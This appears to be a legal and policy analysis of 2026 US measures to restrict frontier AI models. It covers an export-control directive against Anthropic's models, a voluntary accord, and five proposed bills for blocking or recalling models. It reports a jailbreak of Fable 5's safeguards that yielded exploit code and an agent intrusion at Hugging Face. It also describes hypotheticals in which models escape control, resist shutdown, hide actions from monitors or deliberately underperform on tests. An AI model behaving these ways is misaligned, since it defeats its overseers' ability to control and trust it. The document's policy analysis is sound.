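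The order's clause disclaiming mandatory licensing limits only what agencies may do under the third section. Another part of the order preserves all the authority agencies have under other laws, including export controls. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the order as voluntary in form, but as the administration's first direct involvement in evaluating frontier models before deployment.

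### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations doing defensive security work under its Project Glasswing.

Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June. The company now needed a licence to export or transfer either model to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown. Mondaq's *License To Model* (2026) reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply.

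The letter did not order a shutdown, and American citizens could lawfully have kept using both models. But Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both for everyone. Breaking export rules can bring a civil penalty of about $300,000 or more for each violation, and prison if the violation is wilful. A company that had deployed a model to hundreds of millions of people could not safely assume that none of them was foreign.

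Americans therefore lost access only because Anthropic couldn't distinguish them from other users. With reliable identity checks, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 under the same letter while a British hospital's security team lost access. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model. It warns that companies using such a model may have to check whether foreign staff or contractors can reach it through internal software.

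The letter gave no details of the danger, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Several partial explanations have since emerged. The best documented is a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House. Jeffrey Kessler heads the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls. He told members of Congress that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, S&P Global reports.

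A senior official gave a more personal reason for the export controls, saying that Anthropic's reaction to the concerns had damaged the government's trust (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). There was also a report that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, notes that this account has a single source and that Anthropic says officials never raised the matter.

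These explanations call for different remedies. Fixing a gap in the safeguards requires a better filter, while cutting off a Chinese group that has access requires closing its accounts. Distrust of a company is a poor reason to restrict its model unless officials doubt that the company will fix a danger they have found.

Anthropic disputed that the danger was large. It found that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. If this is right, the directive took almost nothing away from attackers. According to Hoefer, one security researcher who saw the Amazon work also rejected the word "jailbreak" and called the work defensive research.

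But Anthropic made the comparisons itself, and its 12 June statement mentioned only the minor, known flaws that were found, not the exploit code. Fable 5 had been public for just three days when the letter arrived, so officials could reasonably have worried that a technique that had already unlocked a little might unlock much more.

Anthropic repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and said the directive did not meet that standard. It also argued that no developer can prevent every jailbreak, so recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would halt nearly all new releases.

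### How the controls ended

Lutnick relaxed the controls in stages. On 26 June he wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5, in a letter quoted in Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026). About 100 organisations regained access, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). On 30 June, 18 days after the directive, the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day.

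In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in the Amazon report in more than 99 percent of cases, but also stops more harmless coding requests. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that it added nationality checks. The government had restricted the model by nationality, then let foreigners use it again once the filtering improved, which suggests that its real concern was the safeguards and that it used export law because that was the fastest tool available.

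Lutnick did attach conditions. Engadget, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that his letter said Anthropic had agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks". Anthropic published four commitments of its own:

- to give government testers early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards;
- to tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse;
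- to provide staff and computing power for joint research;
- to work towards a voluntary security standard for the industry.

It isn't clear whether these commitments are the same as Lutnick's conditions, or what would happen if Anthropic broke them. The company was still consulting the government about which additional Glasswing partners could have Mythos 5, even though the licence requirement had ended.

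Anthropic adds that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. This is awkward for the department, because Kessler had named CAISI when members of Congress asked who assesses the risks of frontier models. CAISI may have formed its view only after the directive, and strong safeguards can still be too weak for a very dangerous model. But the department has not published an assessment that would settle whether the safeguards were adequate.

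### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

In late June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small set of approved customers after a request from the government, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Mayer Brown quotes a 26 June announcement by a developer it does not name, evidently OpenAI. The developer said it had shared its partners' names with the government, called the limit a "short-term step", and expected to make the models more widely available within weeks.

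There is no public evidence of a letter, a licence requirement or a finding that GPT-5.6 was dangerous in this case. In principle, OpenAI could have refused. But Fable 5 was still unavailable when OpenAI agreed, and the company must have known what had happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier. An informal request is also much harder to challenge in court than an order, because the company has formally chosen to comply.

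The voluntary framework was due on 1 August. The administration reportedly finished it early that month but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner asked in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) which models the framework covers, who may see it, and whether a participating developer may share its model with foreign governments.

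The last of these questions also matters outside the United States. If the secret American framework restricts such sharing, Britain's AI Security Institute could lose access to the models it tests.

### The accord and the task forces

On 29 September, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI) signed an accord with President Trump on "super intelligence". It is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The White House unveiled an executive order on the same subject that day, and the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). But the administration was considering making the accord binding, according to *Super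 Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine, 2026).

On 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). On 5 November, the Justice Department announced a task force that will coordinate investigations and lawsuits involving AI and act as the department's main contact with the Force. The task force targets foreign states, criminal organisations, and people or companies that use AI unlawfully, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). It will also advise on laws that promote AI "without burdensome regulation", but its remit does not include approving models before release.

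AI developers still face the threat of export controls. In October, Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, told The Information that these controls can keep AI laboratories in line (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). The Commerce Department, not the Pentagon, sends export-control letters, so his remark doesn't amount to a plan. But he described the controls as a way to discipline developers in general, which goes well beyond Kessler's defence of the June directive as a response to the risks of one model.

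Officials met the accord's signatories on 3 December and set some dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce how it will put internal controls in place. The controls are meant, among other things, to keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face in July. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and a committee of each company's board will "aim" to have reviewed compliance by then. The accord's published terms give no official the power to stop a model's release, even if an auditor finds the model dangerous.

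### How export-control law might reach a model

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licences to export sensitive goods, software and technology. The June directive was lawful only if the Act controls Fable 5 and letting a foreigner use the model counts as exporting it, both of which are doubtful.

The department used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. One of the two provisions it relied on is a section of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. That section expressly mentions informing a company that it needs a licence, but it applies to technologies that agencies have identified through a process meant to include public comment.

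The other provision is a regulation about the risk of diversion to military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks this concern has some factual basis, given the models' reported hacking abilities, but finds no precedent for using the regulation to cover every foreigner. The directive did so, and therefore applied even to a customer's employees in Canada.

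Export regulations define controlled technology as information required to develop, produce or use another item. The letter did not identify that item. A rule from the last days of the Biden administration had extended controls to model weights, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule. According to Mayer Brown, the department had never before treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology.

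The meaning of "export" is an even harder problem for the government. If a company reveals controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States, that legally counts as an export to the person's home country. But someone who sends Fable 5 a question sees only the answer, not the weights or the code. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat this exchange as a release of the technology. BIS wrote in 2016 that merely potential access to technology is not a release. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website, it also said that using cloud software remotely is not an export. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors think BIS lacks that power now.

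The government's best reply is probably that access can transfer some of a model's abilities through distillation, even if the weights never move. Distillation means asking a model a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek do this. The *Harvard Law Review* essay responds by comparing models to ordinary software. An engineer can laboriously reconstruct much of a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the regulations do not count giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

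Another theory, from the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, is that an individual answer could be controlled technology if it contains information needed to develop a controlled item. This theory fits an answer containing a weapon design better than one correcting an essay. At most, it would justify controls on dangerous answers, but the letter covered both models in their entirety.

The regulations also exempt software that is already widely available. The essay suggests that Anthropic might have used this exemption even for Fable 5, and the case for exempting an open-weight model would be much stronger. Export controls would then be weakest against open-weight models, which also cannot be recalled.

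### What notice and review the company gets

An "is informed" letter can take effect at once, without the published draft, public comments and explanation that an agency rule normally requires. A company can appeal, but the appeal goes to the under secretary who heads BIS, and the restriction usually stays in force in the meantime. The company can also apply for a licence, though as far as the public record shows, Anthropic's case ended through negotiation and further letters from Lutnick instead.

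Courts offer companies less protection against the department than against most agencies. Congress exempted decisions under the 2018 Act from the ordinary rules for judicial review, so a company has to show that the department exceeded the statute or violated the Constitution, not just that its decision was arbitrary or unsupported by evidence.

Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June, arguing among other things that the directive exceeded the department's statutory authority. A week later the department lifted the controls, which gave it a good argument that the case was moot. No court seems to have ruled on whether access to a model is an export.

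Anthropic complied and negotiated instead of suing. This was probably sensible for the company, because a lawsuit could easily have lasted longer than 18 days. But it also left the government's legal theory untested, so the government can send the same letter again.

### Other laws the government might use

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president restrict many dealings with foreigners after declaring a national emergency. It reaches further than export law in one way, since American sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. But the Act forbids restrictions on "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. The *Harvard Law Review* essay also considers an existing emergency order on communications technology and finds it a bad fit, because it covers imports from foreign adversaries, not American products that foreigners use. Reddie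 mentions the regulations on international arms traffic as another possible authority.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 is mainly a way to make companies supply the government. It lets the president put government contracts ahead of private ones and gather information about industry. President Biden used it in 2023 to require developers of very large models to report their safety tests, and Trump revoked that order in January 2025. A similar requirement could give officials evidence about a model. Using the Act to keep a model from the public would be much harder to justify, though officials might try to argue that its power to allocate services lets them reserve a model for defence work.

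BIS could use export law in a more orderly way by publishing a temporary control in a category for sensitive items not yet on its main list, as Mayer Brown suggests. Every developer would then know which technical features require a licence. But unless Congress changed the law, BIS would still have to show that remote access is an export.

### What outsiders can check

| Measure | Legal force | What the public can see |
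|---|---|---|
| Order of 2 June | Binds agencies, while developers may decline to take part | The full text, but not the classified benchmark |
| Letter of 12 June | Anthropic needed a licence | The letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June, but not the government's evidence |
| GPT-5.6 request | Apparently none | The developer's announcement, but not the reasons for the request |
| Letters of 26 and 30 June | Ended the licence requirement | Extracts in the press |
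| Framework of August | Voluntary | No official text |
| Accord of 29 September | Voluntary | Its main terms and, since December, some dates |

Some of this secrecy is sensible. Anyone who knew which hacking tasks the NSA uses could train a model to do badly on them, and a detailed account of a jailbreak would help attackers until the developer had fixed the flaw. Neither reason justifies hiding which models the framework covers or how long a review can last.

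### Emergency response or licensing in fact

On the more favourable reading, officials received a credible warning about a powerful model that was already public, and they used the tool they had because the new framework did not yet exist. Mayer Brown takes roughly this view and adds that the letters don't rule out more tailored controls later. The restrictions lasted less than three weeks, trusted defenders got access back first, and the safeguards improved. If the Amazon report had described a way to unlock all of Fable 5's hacking abilities, an authority that needed a month to act would have acted too late.

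Critics see this as a licensing system without the rules that a licensing law would contain. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on 26 June, argued that the order had in practice created involuntary pre-approval, and cited the treatment of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 as proof. Lutnick's statement when the controls ended supports this. He wrote that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", although no law required approval. Hoefer argues more generally that each enforcement decision becomes a precedent, until the precedents work like a rule that nobody has openly debated.

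Critics also fault the administration's treatment of its allies. On 5 June it issued a memorandum telling national-security agencies to ensure that no supplier could disable an AI system that American forces depend on. A week later, Just Security notes, it made Anthropic cut off allied governments that were using Mythos to find weaknesses in their own critical systems. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, said that a country relying on others for its technology could be unplugged overnight. Some critics also raise free-speech objections or suspect favouritism because of Anthropic's separate dispute with the Pentagon.

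An emergency could plausibly explain what the government did on 12 June. It less plausibly explains why the letter gave no reasons, since officials could have told Anthropic in confidence what they had found. It is a much weaker explanation for what followed, because nobody has identified an emergency involving GPT-5.6, and by August the government had a finished framework that it could have published.

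Calling this "licensing" is still a slight overstatement. A developer that releases a model without asking permission breaks no known rule, and the two interventions in June don't establish that every frontier release needs approval. But a developer might receive a letter like the one Anthropic received, so it has good reason to consult officials first. Under a licensing statute, it would at least know which office to apply to, what evidence to submit and when to expect an answer.

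## Bills that would give the US government a power to block

Between July and November 2026, members of Congress introduced five bills that would let federal officials block an AI model. None had become law by early December. They differ most in who would make the decision and how soon a court could overrule it.

The most detailed bill is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would let the commerce secretary suspend a model by order. The American AI Security Act would have the National Security Agency (NSA) review models before release, and the AI Kill Switch Act would allow a shutdown after an incident. A pair of bills from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would halt advanced AI development. Outside Congress, Anthropic has published a framework and circulated a draft bill, and the advocacy group Americans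 for Responsible Innovation (ARI) has proposed a plan in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*.

Proposals to let the government block AI models predate the events of 2026. A December 2024 bill, summarised in AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, would have created an AI safety review office and prohibited the deployment of risky models, but it lapsed. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed compulsory testing by the Energy Department.

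| Design | Who is covered | Trigger | Who decides | Before or after release | If nobody acts | Penalties, review, state law and other terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework (June 2026) | Models above 10^25 operations from developers with large AI revenue or research budgets | One of four listed violations | An agency, perhaps only through a court | Mostly after | The model may be released | Fines tied to global revenue. Fast court review. Overrides state law only if the federal rules are strong. |
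| Anthropic's draft bill (October 2026) | Frontier models | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Either | The model may be released | Overrides some state laws, including California's. |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Any developer of a model above 10^26 operations | Imminent risk on the same scale | The commerce secretary | Either, and during development | The model may be released, and existing orders lapse | Up to $10 million a day, or prison. Court review after a final order. Overrides state rules in three areas. |
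| American AI Security Act (November 2026) | Covered foundation models | NSA recommendations | The NSA | Before | The model may be released | A new review after each substantial modification. |
| AI Kill Switch Act (July 2026) | Systems costing over $100 million in computing, from companies with at least $500 million in revenue from them | An incident that has already happened | The homeland security secretary | After | The model stays available | Up to $20 million a day. Review by a federal appeals court. No override of state law. |
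| Sanders and Casar bills (September 2026) | Systems of at least 10^25 operations | None, because the pause is general | A new department | Before | The pause continues | Up to 20 years in prison for some violations. |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill (2025) | Models above a compute threshold | The developer has not complied with the testing programme | The Energy Department runs the programme | Before | A developer that has complied may release | At least $1 million a day. |
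| ARI's blueprint (2026) | Models of at least 10^26 operations, if the developer spends $100 million a year on training | Present or imminent severe harm | A senior official, then a court | Either, and during development | Emergency orders lapse after 72 hours | States may set stricter rules. The whole law expires after nine years. |

### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model, but only if the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The secretary could, for example, stop a training run or bar a company's own staff from using a model that it never meant to sell. A partial order might forbid a company to publish a model's weights but let it sell access, or cut off anonymous accounts but let hospitals keep using the model.

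A catastrophic risk, in the bill, is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute in one of three ways:

- by helping someone develop or release a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did them, without meaningful human oversight;
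- by escaping the control of its developer or user.

Help that people could get from public sources does not count.

The requirement that a catastrophic risk be "imminent" is weaker than it seems. The bill defines an imminent risk as a "present or impending" one, so the disaster itself could still be some time away. A model that already gives attackers serious help might pose an imminent risk even if nobody is known to be planning an attack. But a judge might well read "imminent" more strictly, since Congress would presumably have included the word for a reason.

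Orders come in two stages. The secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. In an emergency the secretary can skip the notice, but must explain why in writing. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. To keep the restriction in force, the secretary must issue a final order with written findings before then. A final order lasts 90 days, and each renewal requires a new finding based on the facts at that time.

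In the earlier example, a company planned to sell access to a model with weak filters from 1 April 2027. Suppose a licensed evaluator concludes on 20 March that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The evaluator must tell the secretary by 23 March. If the secretary serves a provisional order on 25 March, the company has until 4 April to ask for a hearing. If it asks on the last day, the secretary has until 4 May to decide. The provisional order expires on 9 May, the day before criminals attack the power grid in the example. A final order issued on 6 May would keep the model off the market through the day of the attack. The secretary would have to lift that order once the stronger filters, ready on 1 June, had removed the imminent risk.

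If the secretary never ruled on the company's request for a hearing, there could be no final order, and the model would go on sale after 45 days. Delay would therefore favour the developer, even after officials had intervened.

No court could review a provisional order until there is a final one, except on a claim that the law itself is unconstitutional. If the secretary let a provisional order lapse, a company could lose 45 days of sales without a judge deciding whether the evidence was good enough. The secretary could not then issue another provisional order on the same facts. The controls on Anthropic's models in June lasted 18 days, so one provisional order would have been long enough to cover them.

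The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington. The order stays in force during the case unless the judge suspends it. The judge would ask whether the decision was arbitrary, capricious or unlawful, checking that it was reasoned and based on evidence rather than deciding the question afresh. This is deferential, but Anthropic could not have relied on even this test in June, because Congress exempted export-control decisions from it.

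The bill would also make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue to stop any other restriction imposed for that reason. But this might not have prevented the letter of 12 June, which rested partly on the danger that foreign military-intelligence users would obtain the technology. The department could have argued that this was a different reason, and Anthropic would have had to persuade a judge that catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real one.

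Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and wilful violators could face up to ten years in prison. Orders would normally extend to modified versions of the model and to new models trained largely on its outputs. They would not bind a third party who had already downloaded the weights, unless that person knew of the order and was acting with the developer.

Officials could raise the compute threshold above 10^26 operations but not lower it, even as training becomes more efficient. ARI would have the regulator adjust its threshold as compute becomes a worse guide to capability, and eventually replace it with one based on capabilities.

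### Persuading a judge first

Anthropic's June framework gives policymakers a menu. An agency could act if it found one of four violations:

1. The developer has not completed and published the required reports and evaluations.
2. The outside evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
3. The evaluator did not have enough time or access.
4. A risk assessment or outside evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophic harm from the developer's models as deployed, even with active safeguards.

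The first three concern the quality of the evidence. An agency with little technical skill could tell that a report is missing or that an evaluator had only two days with a model. Only the fourth concerns danger, and one of the optional safeguards would prevent the agency from relying on its own view of it. With that safeguard, if intelligence officials knew of a threat that the developer and its evaluator had both missed, the agency would have no ground to act.

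Developers would only have to engage an outside evaluator "regularly", so none of the three remedies described earlier would require an evaluation before each release. A company with a clean record could therefore release a dangerous new model before any evaluator had studied it. The agency's strongest remedy against that company would be to ban it from deploying further models.

The other safeguards are also optional. Legislators could require the agency to go to court for every remedy and to treat equally capable models alike, and they could give developers fast judicial review.

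The October draft bill would require the Commerce Department to go to the same Washington court for any suspension, and CNA reports that no other department or official could suspend a model. The risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, be on the same scale as in the FRONTIER Act, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. The June framework required only a "significant" risk and had a fourth category, automated research that could make the other dangers worse.

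Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The court procedure alone supports that judgment. Under the FRONTIER Act, deployment stops before a judge reviews whether the secretary acted reasonably, while under Anthropic's draft the model stays available until a judge is convinced. Both approaches can lead to the same result when the evidence is overwhelming. When the evidence is incomplete, as it usually will be shortly before a release, developers, including Anthropic, would do much better under Anthropic's draft.

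ARI proposes a middle option, in which a senior official could issue an emergency order that takes effect immediately but lapses after 72 hours unless the government asks a court to extend it. If the government does so, the order would stay in force for a fixed period while the court considers the case. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm to uphold the order. In the power-grid example, the government would have to take an order issued at noon on 25 March to court by noon on 28 March or let it lapse. Under the FRONTIER Act, the case might not reach a judge until May.

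A less prominent part of ARI's plan might stop models more often. Each developer's safety framework would have to state the conditions for halting development or deployment. If a safeguard's adequacy was disputed, the developer should wait until the dispute was resolved. Such disputes are common, and the rule doesn't require a finding of imminent harm. It would reverse the usual default, because officials could delay a model just by remaining unconvinced that a safeguard was adequate.

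### Where the evidence would come from

The FRONTIER Act would rely on private evaluators, called independent verification organisations, that the Commerce Department licenses. It would require very large developers to hire one, meaning companies that took in more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the previous three years. The department could also demand an extra assessment at any time, for example after an accident.

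Smaller developers would not need such an evaluator, but the secretary could still stop their models. That power makes sense for safety, since a model from a company with less revenue can be just as dangerous. However, the exemption would leave officials with the least outside evidence about the companies with the smallest safety teams.

An evaluator would regularly assess whether a company reduces risk enough for the expected benefits of its models to outweigh the catastrophic risk. The drug regulator makes a similar comparison, with the difficulties discussed earlier. To issue an emergency order, the secretary would have to show an imminent catastrophic risk, but would not have to weigh it against the model's benefits.

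ARI is more doubtful about private evaluators. It finds no healthy market for them and wants government teams to do all the examinations at first and to watch developers continuously, as the Federal Reserve watches the largest banks. Private evaluators could take over some of the work later. Developers would pay them through a fund run by the regulator, and the government would eventually choose one of the two evaluators for each kind of risk. Under Anthropic's October draft, developers could pay their evaluators directly as long as the payment did not depend on the result. That rule prevents developers from paying for a favorable result, but evaluators would still have a reason to please developers they want to keep as clients.

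The two plans also differ on liability. The FRONTIER Act would protect a licensed evaluator from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless the victim could prove wilful misconduct. ARI would accept limited protection while the government was also examining the same risks, but would reduce it once the public depended mainly on private evaluators. ARI's position is persuasive, because an evaluator that is paid by the developer and protected from lawsuits has little to lose from a careless approval except its licence.

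### Reviewing models before release

The American AI Security Act, from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, would create the NSA review window of 30 or 60 days described earlier. MeriTalk reports that the Commerce Department would write the detailed rules with the Defense Department, the NSA and others. Reviewers would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

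A developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deployment, so the agency could delay a model without showing that a catastrophe was imminent. This would give the NSA more discretion, on the subjects it covers, than the commerce secretary would have under the FRONTIER Act. But the NSA would have less time, and the subjects that MeriTalk lists do not include loss of control, the danger that the Hugging Face attack illustrated.

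Each substantial modification would need its own review, so a company that made four in a year could have new versions under review for 120 to 240 days of that year. The number of reviews would depend heavily on how the rules defined "substantial". The company could presumably keep selling the old version in the meantime, so how much it lost by waiting would depend on how much better each new version was. If a modification fixed a dangerous flaw, the public would be left with the less safe version during the review.

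Hawley and Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would make testing compulsory, but a company that cooperated fully could apparently still deploy a model with alarming test results. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a testing programme in the Energy Department for every developer above a compute threshold. The text on Congress.wiki forbids deployment only by a developer that has not met its duties under the programme, which include handing over detailed information about the model, and that clause does not require a good result. The department would also have to draw up a plan for permanent federal oversight, which Congress could use to add a veto.

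OpenAI has likewise proposed mandatory testing without a government veto over release. ARI notes that Google has also published a blueprint for federal legislation. Mandatory tests would give American officials the guaranteed access that Britain's AI Security Institute lacks. But officials might then know that a model was dangerous and have no new authority to stop it, and they would be strongly tempted to use export controls again.

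### Shutting down a model after an incident

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the homeland security secretary issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. A warning from an evaluator would not be enough. The secretary would act through the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the civilian cyber-defence agency.

Not all of these incidents involve harm. One kind requires at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage from conduct the developer or operator did not intend. The others include a system resisting a lawful instruction to shut down, hiding an action from the software that monitors it, or pursuing a goal its developer or operator did not intend. A coding assistant that concealed one harmless but unauthorised change could count as one of these incidents. The secretary's response would have to be proportionate,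 so a full shutdown in that case would be hard to defend.

The bill is better suited to runaway systems than to criminal misuse. If someone deliberately used a model to attack a power grid, the attacker would have intended the damage even though the developer had not. Whether the damage counted under the bill might then depend on whether the attacker was an "operator", a word the bill does not define. The bill covers companies that offer their systems through a hosted service, a programming interface or a similar mechanism, so it may not cover a developer that only publishes its model's weights.

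A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider. The shutdown would stay in force while the secretary reconsidered, and the request would fail if the secretary did not answer within five days. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order, whereas under the FRONTIER Act it would have to wait for a second, final order.

Suddenly turning off a model that utilities or hospitals depend on could itself cause harm, so the bill would have the department consider gentler measures when it writes the rules, such as slowing a system down, disabling one capability, or moving users to a backup or an earlier version. This provision would be useful in any law that allows a recall.

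### Stopping development until a new department is ready

The pause in the Sanders and Casar bills, S. 5493 and H.R. 10538, would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was ready and would not depend on a finding about any particular model. According to The Standard, the House version would also ban artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI that surpasses human abilities in most fields or could destroy or disempower humanity. People who recklessly broke some of its provisions could face up to 20 years in prison, and others could face a ten-year ban from the industry.

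Congress would have to fund the department and the Senate would have to confirm its leaders, so opponents of AI could prolong the pause by withholding money or votes. Opponents of the law might do the same because they dislike the department, unintentionally prolonging the pause. The ban on modifying advanced systems, if taken literally, would also stop a company from retraining a model to remove a dangerous flaw. The argument for accepting these drawbacks depends on the belief that the next generation of models is too dangerous to build, whatever tests of the present one show.

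### State bans and the dispute over preemption

State legislators came close to banning dangerous releases before Congress took up the question. California's SB 1047 would have forbidden developers to release a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. New York's legislature passed a similar ban in June 2025 as part of the RAISE Act, which defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Both bills would have let developers judge the risk themselves, without a licence, and let the state's attorney general sue if they judged wrongly. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the ban and left mainly duties to publish safety plans and report incidents.

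Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, has since become the main obstacle to a federal bill. The technology industry wants a single set of national rules. A trade group, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which states enacted 131. Its chief economist estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. But Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that about $561 billion of this is tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, which the group assumes rather than demonstrates. The estimate has very little bearing on laws on catastrophic risk, which affect only a handful of companies.

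Attempts to override state laws without putting strong federal rules in their place have gone badly. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. President Trump then ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband money. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil-liberties group, argues that neither the president nor an agency can on its own cancel state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

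Obernolte and Trahan's first attempt was the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft from June 2026. It would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists the labour federation AFL-CIO and the consumer group Public Citizen among the organisations that scrutinised this provision. Brad Carson, ARI's president, told Roll Call (2026) that the draft would turn "the current floor on state AI legislation" into a federal ceiling. Under a ceiling, states could not add stricter rules.

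The FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, would preempt fewer state laws than the June draft but would do so permanently, because its section on state law has no expiry date. It would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers covering transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. States could still protect children, apply general laws and regulate how businesses use AI. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, praised the narrower preemption in a statement carried by Capitol Releases.

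The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the laws the clause targets. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on an online forum, objects that the federal replacement might not survive a court challenge, which could leave the public with neither state nor federal protections. It also criticizes the FRONTIER Act for dropping the June draft's whistleblower protections, without which an employee could lose their job after reporting a danger to the Commerce Department. Those protections matter for a blocking power because officials may need someone inside the company to tell them that a model is dangerous.

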